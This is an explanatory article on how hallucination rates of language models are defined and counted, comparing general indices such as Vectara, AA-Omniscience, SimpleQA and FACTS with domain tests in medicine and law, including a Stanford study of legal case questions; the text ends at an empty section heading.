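# Hallucination testing of language models in medicine and law, and why the results differ from general indices

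## What does a hallucination test count?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in the large body of writing it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do many of the research tools sold to law firms and the note-writing tools sold to hospitals. The text is fluent even when it contains a falsehood or credits a source with something the source does not contain. Researchers call both failures hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it much as other researchers do, as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support.

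Two kinds of test measure how often models hallucinate. A general index is a public leaderboard that gives each model one score across many subjects. A domain test uses the questions, documents or tasks of a single profession, such as medicine or law. Domain tests in those two professions often report much higher rates than the best-known general indices. Models may be less reliable in those fields, but the tests may also count differently. Two testers can publish very different percentages for the same set of answers, because each has to decide what counts as an error, what total to divide the errors by, how to treat "I don't know", and who marks the answers.

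### False statements, fabricated references and misgrounded claims

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains how it marked legal research tools using the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A good answer says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision. An answer that no such right exists is a false statement. An answer that says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning, is a misgrounded claim, because the statement is true and the case is real but the case does not support the statement. An answer that says yes and cites a case no court ever decided contains a fabricated reference. Fabricated references made hallucination famous among lawyers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a $5,000 fine for lawyers who submitted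 invented cases they believed were real.

The same distinctions hold in medicine. People with two copies of a gene variant called HFE C282Y can accumulate too much iron. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, quote a model's answer that 28.4% of the men in this group and 1.2% of the women have documented disease from the excess iron. If those figures are right, a model that swaps them makes a false statement. If it gives them correctly but cites a nonexistent journal article, the reference is a fabrication. If it instead links to a real hospital page about iron deficiency that contains neither figure, the claim is misgrounded.

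Misgrounded claims are the hardest of these to catch because somebody has to open the source and read it, whereas a quick search of a legal or medical database exposes an invented source. Magesh and colleagues argue that this makes misgrounding potentially more dangerous than inventing a source. Some testers divide citations into finer categories. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers used a separate category for links that led to the right information but in a different source from the one named. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also considers whether a real, supporting source is adequate for the user's purpose, given its date, its study design and the patients it covers, which few tests check.

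Tests differ in how they treat a true statement with no citation. Magesh and colleagues call it ungrounded and count it as an incomplete answer, which their hallucination rate excludes. Wu and colleagues require at least one source in the response to support each medical statement, so an uncited true statement fails unless a source given elsewhere in the response supports it.

### Answering from memory and answering from documents

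In a closed-book test, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. It will probably give 1954 as the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, because many documents mention it. If asked for the year of an obscure trial court ruling, it may give one that merely sounds right. In an open-book test, the model has documents to work from. The tester may supply them, such as a clinical note to summarise, or the system may search a database and give the model what it finds before it answers. The search step is called retrieval, and the process of searching and then answering is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

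Models can fail closed-book and open-book tests for different reasons. A wrong closed-book answer points to a gap in what the model learned, or to its failure to recognise the gap. In an open-book test, the search may return the wrong case, or the model may misread the right one.

Hallucination tests also tend to use different standards of truth. A closed-book answer has to match the facts, while a summary has to match its source. In their comparison of benchmarks in *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that these standards can give different results. If a summary of a clinical note adds a penicillin allergy that the note does not mention, the addition is unsupported even if the patient has the allergy. If the note gives a wrong dose and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to its source but factually wrong.

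### Claims, answers, summaries and citations

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and its value depends on the unit counted. Testers may count whole answers, single citations, or single claims, which are minimal statements that can each be checked on their own. The software company Vectara counts whole summaries for its leaderboard. Wu and colleagues compute three figures from one set of responses: the share of web addresses that lead to a working page, the share of statements that some source supports, and the share of responses in which every statement has support. The third figure is usually much lower than the others because a single unsupported statement rules out the whole response.

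Suppose that 3% of a model's claims are wrong, that the errors fall independently of one another, and that each answer makes ten claims. An answer is free of error only if all ten claims are right, which has a probability of 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.74. So about 26% of answers contain at least one error:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

Suppose 3% of a model's claims are false, its errors are independent, and each answer contains ten claims. A tester who counts false claims will report a rate of 3%, and one who counts answers with at least one false claim will report about 26%. The second rate would be about 14% with five claims per answer and 46% with twenty, even though the model's accuracy per claim is the same. A test that asks for long explanations and counts whole answers will therefore report a higher rate than one that asks for a date.

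The assumption that errors are independent is often doubtful, since a model that misunderstands a question is likely to get several claims wrong at once. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 30 of the thousand claims are wrong, the errors could affect as few as three answers or as many as thirty. For this reason, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both claim-level and answer-level rates, along with the number of wrong claims in each answer. A lawyer might reasonably care about either rate, because one faulty sentence can ruin a brief, but an answer with one error takes less work to repair than an answer with eight.

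A claim-level error rate depends on how the tester splits the text into claims. Wu and colleagues split the sentence about iron overload into two statements, one for men and one for women. If only the figure for women is wrong, the unsplit sentence counts as one error out of one claim, and the split version counts as one out of two. Belikova and Rykov note that how the text is split and which statements are considered checkable determine the denominator of the final score, so claim-level results from different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

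### Denominators and abstentions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 short questions. It gets 60 right, 25 wrong and 5 partly right, and responds to the other 10 with "I don't know", which testers call abstention. Its wrong answers are 25% of all questions, but 27.8% of the 90 it attempted. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this second kind of denominator for short questions. The wrong answers are also 62.5% of the 40 questions that the model did not get fully right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a general index of the same name, which uses this last fraction as its hallucination rate.

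All three rates are valid, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that the model answers a question wrongly, and the second is the chance that an answer it gives is wrong. The third is how often the model makes something up instead of holding back when it lacks the right answer. The 62.5% figure does not mean that most of the model's answers are false.

The table adds two variations. In one, the same model guesses on the ten questions it had left unanswered and gets two right. In the other, a better-informed model answers every question.

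| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 25% | 27.8% | 62.5% |
| Same model, guessing | 62 | 5 | 33 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 86.8% |
| Better-informed model | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The better-informed model makes the fewest errors but has the worst figure in the last column. The guessing model gains two points of accuracy over its more cautious version but gives eight more false answers, and a leaderboard that ranked by accuracy alone would place it higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this a central criticism. Plain right-or-wrong marking gives an abstention the same zero as a mistake, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

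Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain and score zero. A model that is 95% confident can expect half a point, so it should answer.

Whether abstention counts as a failure depends on the question. Bang and colleagues treat it as a failure on questions drawn from Wikipedia, which all the models presumably saw in training, and as the right response to questions about animals or medicines that do not exist. Abstention can also be acceptable on false-premise questions, which contain a mistaken or invented fact. If a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the best reply is that she joined the majority, but Magesh and colleagues also accept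 a refusal that says no relevant source was found.

How refusals affect a hallucination rate depends on the unit counted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages, reports one rate per package mentioned and one per response. Refusals mention no packages, so they lower the per-response rate but don't change the per-package rate. The same applies in law. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 legal questions and gives one citation in each of the other 50 responses. If ten of those citations are invented, the model has fabricated 20% of its citations, but only 10% of its responses contain a fabrication.

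### Who marks, and how strictly

Magesh and colleagues marked the answers by hand, which is slow and takes legal training. For example, they count a citation as misgrounded if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, even when the tool has reported the document accurately, and a marker without legal knowledge could easily miss the error. Larger tests mostly use a judge model, a second language model that compares each answer with a reference answer or each claim with a source. A judge model can mark thousands of answers, but its mistakes affect the published hallucination rate.

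Markers also need a rule for doubtful cases. Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or does not cover it, and they also publish a strict rate that counts only contradictions. In the 100-question example, counting the five partly right answers as wrong would raise the error rate on attempted questions from 27.8% to 33.3%. Magesh and colleagues are more lenient, and mark an answer as correct if it is accurate but does not fully address the question.

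### Why authors define the word differently

Much of the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination comes from changes in how the word has been used. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover factual errors in general. The paper gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge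 might call it correct.

Other authors define the word more narrowly to separate failures that need different fixes. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and they treat factual error separately. If a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest summer Olympics after the Paris games, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination by their definition. The same would be true of a model that recites a withdrawn treatment guideline or an overruled precedent, though a doctor or lawyer would hardly find that answer acceptable. Magesh and colleagues, who write about tools for lawyers, check answers against current law.

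Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), whose paper *HALLUHARD* presents a benchmark covering both medicine and law, do not count errors caused by retrieval, stale or biased training data, or faulty reasoning. They argue that these reflect different abilities and need separate tests. Alansari and Luqman do count faulty reasoning, such as a model calculating 5 + 5 × 5 as 50.

Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination if the model expresses doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that it does not, because a hedge warns the reader to check. Of the papers they examined from five leading conferences, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own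 work had done so.

Commercial uses of the term "hallucination" can be narrower than any of these. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues take to mean only that the links lead to real documents. They remark that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations by that standard.

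Medical authors often define hallucination broadly. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* discusses a definition that includes any incorrect or misleading medical information that could harm clinical decisions, which covers biased conclusions and bad reasoning as well as invented information. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, by contrast, treats hallucination as one of six categories of error, alongside omission, misinterpretation and flawed reasoning. These differences make it hard to combine results across studies. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives no combined rate, partly because its sources define hallucination differently.

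## What do the general hallucination indices measure?

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and testers soon published three very different scores for it. Vectara found hallucinations in 13.6% of the model's summaries. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, where a model answers hard factual questions from memory. On Google's own FACTS suite, the model failed about 31% of the test items. The scores differ because the testers set different tasks and divided the failures by different totals.

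### Vectara: summarising a supplied text

Vectara sells businesses software that searches their documents and answers questions from them. The company has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023, according to its own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

The test is open-book. Vectara gives a model a passage and asks for a concise, factual summary. The prompt tells the model to use only what the passage contains, to draw no inferences, and to keep the summary to a fifth of the passage's length at most. Vectara then runs the passage and the summary through HHEM, its own detection model, which returns a number between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A model may also reply that it is unable to summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the calculation and publishes a separate answer rate, so that readers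 can spot a model that keeps its score down by declining difficult passages:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ summaries written

If a model declines to summarize 50 of 1,000 passages and HHEM flags 95 of its 950 summaries, its hallucination rate is 10%. A flagged summary counts the same whether it contains one wrong date or an invented event.

Vectara's first dataset contained about 1,000 short articles. By April 2025 the best model in its table, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and many others were within two percentage points of it. People who say that leading models hallucinate about 1% of the time are often quoting this edition. Because so many models had similar scores near the top, Vectara concluded that the test no longer separated them well.

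In November 2025, Vectara introduced a new dataset of 7,731 texts, some as long as 32,000 tokens (well over 20,000 English words). The texts come from ten fields, including medicine and law, and Vectara rates about half of them as highly complex. One of its examples of a simple text is a news article about panic attacks. Its example of a complex text is a page from a chip manual explaining which pins control the start-up sequence.

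Hallucination rates rose sharply when Vectara changed its test, though the models themselves had not become less reliable. The lowest rate on the new dataset was 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Several reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, exceeded 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Three months earlier, in August 2025, GPT-5 had scored 1.4% on the old dataset, and Grok 4 had scored 4.8%. The change in the test therefore multiplied GPT-5's published rate by at least seven.

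Part of the increase comes from harder material. Vectara reports that rates are higher on complex texts than on simple ones and generally rise with text length. Length may also matter because the prompt allows longer summaries of longer texts, and longer summaries contain more claims that could be wrong. If 0.3% of a model's claims were unsupported, about 1.5% of five-claim summaries would contain an error, and about 11% of forty-claim ones. These hypothetical figures happen to be close to GPT-5's two scores, but HHEM scores the summary as a whole, and nobody has shown that summary length explains the difference. Vectara also reworded its prompt when it changed the dataset, so the published results don't isolate the effect of any single change.

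The difference between Vectara's old and new figures affects comparisons with tests in medicine and law. A 10% error rate in a legal test on long contracts, for example, would look alarming beside the old figures but unremarkable beside the new ones. Someone who compared it only with the old figures could easily mistake an effect of document length for an effect of legal content.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to HHEM and to a product that corrects hallucinations. It recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the company has published unflattering scores for its own earlier test. But it keeps the dataset private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and the ranking depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Vectara acknowledges limitations in existing detection methods in a paper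 that introduces an alternative called FaithJudge, a judge model that works from examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The company uses FaithJudge for a second leaderboard that adds question answering and writing text from structured data.

### AA-Omniscience: answering from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original test had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six broad fields, two of which are health and law.

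An automated agent wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. Jackson and colleagues say the agent discarded or revised ambiguous questions, and that they tested the questions on models from several leading laboratories to ensure the final set was hard enough. The error rate therefore depends partly on the choice of questions that models find difficult, and would be lower on an easier set.

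Under the instructions, the model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model then classifies each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempted.

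Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. The headline score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is:

index = 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate, as noted earlier, divides the wrong answers by all those that were not fully right:

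hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

Because this formula leaves out correct answers, a model can have the highest accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate if it usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The published results include several examples. In the table, the shares of wrong answers and some of the index scores are derived from each model's other published figures.

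| Model | Test edition and date | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | Original, Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original, late 2025 | 54% | 40% | 88% | about 14 |
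| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, Sept 2026 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Version 1.1, Nov 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at launch. It failed to get 61% of the questions fully right and answered 81% of those wrong, or 49% of the whole test. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch because it abstained far more often, but its accuracy was so low that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate in the table, but GPT-5 got a larger share of its answers wrong.

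In a September 2026 comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, as the newer model attempted more questions. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of the whole test. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the index score did not change.

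Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had a rate of 1% on the original test in a 2026 Artificial Analysis ranking. A model that small can store few facts, so it presumably got this rate by declining to answer almost every question. Jackson and colleagues point out a related weakness in the index. A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Of those 36, the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

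The index also gives right and wrong answers equal weight, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Under the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer would lose nine points. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and roughly 12% wrong, would then score about −29, below the zero it would get for answering nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more. Still, a hospital pharmacist would probably want a scheme closer to Kalai and colleagues' than to the index's.

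Artificial Analysis revised the original question set in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that most models could now answer and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also uses a new judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, and the company warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

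Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 with an index score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy when OpenAI released it in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4% at its medium setting.

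Progress over the year has been large by any of these measures. The best index score was 4.8 in November 2025 and is now 67 on a harder set of questions. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the version 1.1 questions, and when that version launched, 86 models scored almost the same on the published and withheld questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

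The share of all questions answered wrongly is usually a better figure to compare with medical or legal test results than the hallucination rate, because most of those tests divide errors by all answers or by all answers attempted. Claude Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, but it answers only about 12% of all questions wrongly. Comparing the 57% with the error rate of a legal tool that errs in 20% of its answers would make the legal tool seem far more reliable than Fable.

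### Short questions, long answers and search

A third family of tests has no single formula. It began with trivia-style questions and now includes essays, web searches and images.

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) describe a set of 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer that should not change over time. Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently, and the writers kept only questions that at least one attempt by an OpenAI model had got wrong. A judge model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. (The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model has to do well on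 both.)

GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, but it declined to answer 35% and so gave far fewer incorrect answers.

Web search soon raised these scores. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on SimpleQA, a gain of more than 50 points. There was little room for a higher score, because the original study estimated that about 3% of its reference answers were wrong or disputable. The test's design made the gain easier, since the question writers had to supply web pages that supported each answer, and a search engine had a good chance of finding one. Without search, the test was still hard in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned set of 1,000 of the questions.

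LongFact tests longer answers. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each asking for a detailed account of a concept or of a particular person, place, event or object. Their marking system splits an answer into separate facts, runs Google searches on each, and decides whether the results support it. Precision is *S*/(*S* + *N*), where *S* is the number of supported facts in the answer and *N* the number of unsupported ones. Recall is *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* is a number the researchers choose to represent how many facts a reader might want. The score, F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

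Suppose *K* is 64, one of the values the paper uses. An answer with 40 supported facts and 2 unsupported ones has a precision of 95%, a recall of 62.5% and a score of about 75%. A longer answer with 80 supported facts and 8 unsupported ones has a precision of 91%, full recall and a score of about 95%. The second answer scores much higher despite containing four times as many errors. This scoring may suit someone who wants a broad introduction to a subject, but it suits a lawyer much less, because somebody has to find and remove all eight errors before filing a brief.

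Other testers use the LongFact prompts and report only the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI did this in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, and found that around 1% of claims were wrong for the reasoning version when it could browse the web. The share of answers with at least one wrong claim would be higher, since an answer can contain many claims.

Google's FACTS began in December 2024 as a grounding test. The model receives a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and several judge models check whether every part of its response is supported by the document. They also reject responses that fail to meet the request, which stops a model from scoring well by writing something short and safe. Vectara's test has no equivalent check. A year later Google added three more tests, which cover closed-book questions, questions that require web search and questions about images. The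 overall FACTS score is the unweighted average of the four scores.

Gemini 3 Pro led the new suite at its launch in December 2025 with 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on the search questions, 76.4% from memory, 69.0% on grounding and 46.1% on images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* overstates the problem when it says that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time, because abstentions and incomplete answers also lose marks and the image questions lower the average. The gap between the search and memory scores doesn't measure the benefit of searching, because the two sets of questions are different. SimpleQA gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same questions with and without search.

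### What doctors and lawyers need that these tests omit

Vectara's test most closely resembles tasks such as summarizing a patient's record or a long contract, but it checks only for things that the summary adds or changes. A summary that omits the patient's blood thinner can score perfectly. The test also compares each summary with a single passage, which it treats as true. But a medical record may contain two notes that disagree about a dose, or a later amendment may have superseded a contract, and spotting such conflicts is often the most important part of the job.

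AA-Omniscience includes health and law, and how models score in those fields compared with other fields is a separate matter from their overall results. But the format leaves out a good deal, because every question needs one short, exact answer. One example from Jackson and colleagues asks which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law (the Privy Council is the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries). A lawyer who knows the name of the case still has to work out whether the decision binds the court in question and whether the client's facts are different enough for it not to apply. The testers removed ambiguous questions, which made marking more dependable but also excluded the kind of question that people take to a lawyer. The test also cannot detect misgrounded claims, because the model cites nothing.

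SimpleQA has much the same limits. Models that can search score high on it, but on questions whose answers someone had already found on the open web. Legal research often depends on subscription databases, and the hard part may be choosing between several real cases that support different conclusions. LongFact counts facts without weighing them, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong birthplace. The FACTS grounding test includes medical and legal documents, but the tester picks the document, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would rely on the wrong one.

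Artificial Analysis runs separate tests for some legal and medical work. Its evaluations page lists one built with Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Models read case files and draft documents for 120 legal tasks, and a draft that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Another test, MLCR-AA, uses long, fragmented medical records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record.

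## How often do models invent or misstate law when they answer from memory?

The most widely quoted error rates for AI in law come from an early closed-book test. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about randomly chosen American federal court cases. The best, GPT-4, gave false answers to 58% of the questions that could be checked against a database. In 2026, a different test found that one version of GPT-4o had invented or misidentified only about 1% of the cases it cited in draft legal documents. Models improved between the two tests, but the second test also let the model choose which cases to cite.

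### Questions about random cases

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the trial-level district courts, the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. They balanced the sample across years and, for the lower courts, across regions, so it contains many old and little-known rulings that a practising lawyer would seldom need.

The researchers wrote 14 kinds of question. The easiest ask whether a case exists, which court decided it, where its text appears and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones ask for a quotation, or whether the court upheld the decision under appeal. The hardest ask whether two cases agree, or what a case held, meaning the legal point that later courts should follow. The researchers put more than 200,000 queries to each of four models: GPT-4 (a November 2023 preview), GPT-3.5 (a June 2023 release), Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

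Existing databases hold the answers to nine of the 14 kinds of question. For example, one database lists who wrote each Supreme Court opinion, and the citation service Shepard's records whether later decisions followed or rejected earlier ones. Software compared each model's answer with the record, allowing small differences in names and quotations. Mismatches counted as hallucinations, but abstentions did not.

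The table gives the error rates of the best and worst models when the prompt included three sample questions with answers.

| Question | GPT-4, Supreme Court | GPT-4, appeals | GPT-4, district | Llama 2, Supreme Court | Llama 2, appeals | Llama 2, district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% | under 1% | 68% | 87% |
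| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Quote a passage | 85% | 64% | 74% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Name a case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| When did a court overrule it? | 73% | – | – | 98% | – | – |
| Do these two cases agree? | 45% | – | – | 50% | – | – |

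GPT-4's overall error rate of 58% is an average of rates from 0% to 96%, so a different mix of questions would give a different overall rate. The model made no errors on which court decided a Supreme Court case because the prompt included the citation, which names a series of volumes that prints only Supreme Court opinions. For a trial ruling, it had to pick one of 94 district courts and was wrong 83% of the time, while a random guess would be wrong about 99% of the time. An error rate of 50% on whether a court affirmed or reversed is no better than tossing a coin.

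On average across all the questions, models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they did better on well-known cases than on obscure ones, and worst on the oldest and newest decisions. Some wrong answers followed a pattern, such as Llama 2 naming Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice, far too often when asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion.

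The wording of the prompt greatly affected the results for some questions. When GPT-3.5 was asked to quote from appeals or district court opinions, its error rate was 0% without sample answers in the prompt and 100% with them. It can't have memorized thousands of obscure opinions and then failed to quote any of them correctly once it was given samples, so it almost certainly declined to quote until the samples showed that an answer was expected. Dahl and colleagues say that abstentions were generally rare and had little effect on their findings, but abstentions seem to have determined the result on this question.

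The researchers also asked questions with false premises, such as why a judge had dissented when the judge had not, or in what year a Supreme Court case was overruled when it never had been. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and the false overruling in 53%. PaLM 2 accepted nearly all of the false premises. Llama 2 accepted hardly any, but often because it denied that the real case or judge existed, which the researchers scored as a success.

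### Why the published ranges differ

Dahl and colleagues released the first version of their paper, without GPT-4, on 2 January 2024. Their summary, Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), gives hallucination rates of 69% to 88%. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, reported 69% for GPT-3.5, 72% for PaLM 2 and 88% for Llama 2. The revised version of June 2024 added GPT-4, at 58%, which widened the range to 58% to 88%. The journal article gives the same range.

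The range of 58% to 82% comes from later descriptions of the study by Magesh and colleagues, who include all four of the original authors, and from a Stanford HAI article about their work. Neither version of the original paper has 82% as the top of its range, so the figure to quote is 88%. The 82% may be a slip, or it may come from counting each of the nine kinds of question equally, which gives Llama 2 a rate of about 83%.

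Each of these ranges runs from the best model to the worst, so it is not a margin of error for a typical model. The ranges also exclude the five kinds of question that had no answer in a database.

### Using contradictions in place of an answer key

No database lists the holding of every case. For holdings and four similar questions, Dahl and colleagues asked a model the same thing twice, at a setting that lets its answers vary. They then had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If a model replies once that a court allowed a police search and once that the court ruled it illegal, at least one of the replies is false. The researchers used 100 cases from each level of court, and found contradictions at these rates:

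| Question | GPT-4, Supreme Court | GPT-4, appeals | GPT-4, district | Llama 2, Supreme Court | Llama 2, appeals | Llama 2, district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What were the facts? | 46% | 75% | 71% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| How did the case reach this court? | 47% | 66% | 73% | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| What happened to it afterwards? | 8% | 45% | 48% | 77% | 62% | 67% |
| What was the main legal question? | 57% | 81% | 76% | 92% | 96% | 89% |
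| What did the court hold? | 60% | 83% | 77% | 92% | 95% | 84% |

GPT-4 seems to have judged contradictions competently. Two of the researchers labelled answers to 100 of the queries and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.87 and 0.77, and with each other it was 0.79.

The method misses any error that a model repeats. For example, GPT-4's rate was 8% on questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it usually replied that the case had ended there and so rarely contradicted itself. In fact, the Supreme Court often sends cases back to a lower court. Repeated errors were also common on the questions that had an answer key. Dahl and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of those questions and compared how often a model repeated its main answer with how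 often that answer was right. The gap averaged 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2.

When a model gives two contradictory answers to the same question, at least one is false, but the other may be true. The contradiction rate is therefore a lower bound on how often a model gives at least one false answer in two attempts, and half that rate is a lower bound on the share of answers that are false. The paper treats the full rate as a lower bound on the hallucination rate, which is slightly too strong. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the holdings of 60% of the Supreme Court cases, so at least 30% of its answers about them were false.

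The true rate was probably much higher than this minimum. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 of the model-written holdings from this dataset by hand in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination. If the other 258 were all wrong, the error rate in that sample was 86%. The contradiction rate for holdings, averaged over the four models and three levels of court, was 82.5%, so counting contradictions seems to have given a fairly close estimate on this question.

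### Cases the model chooses

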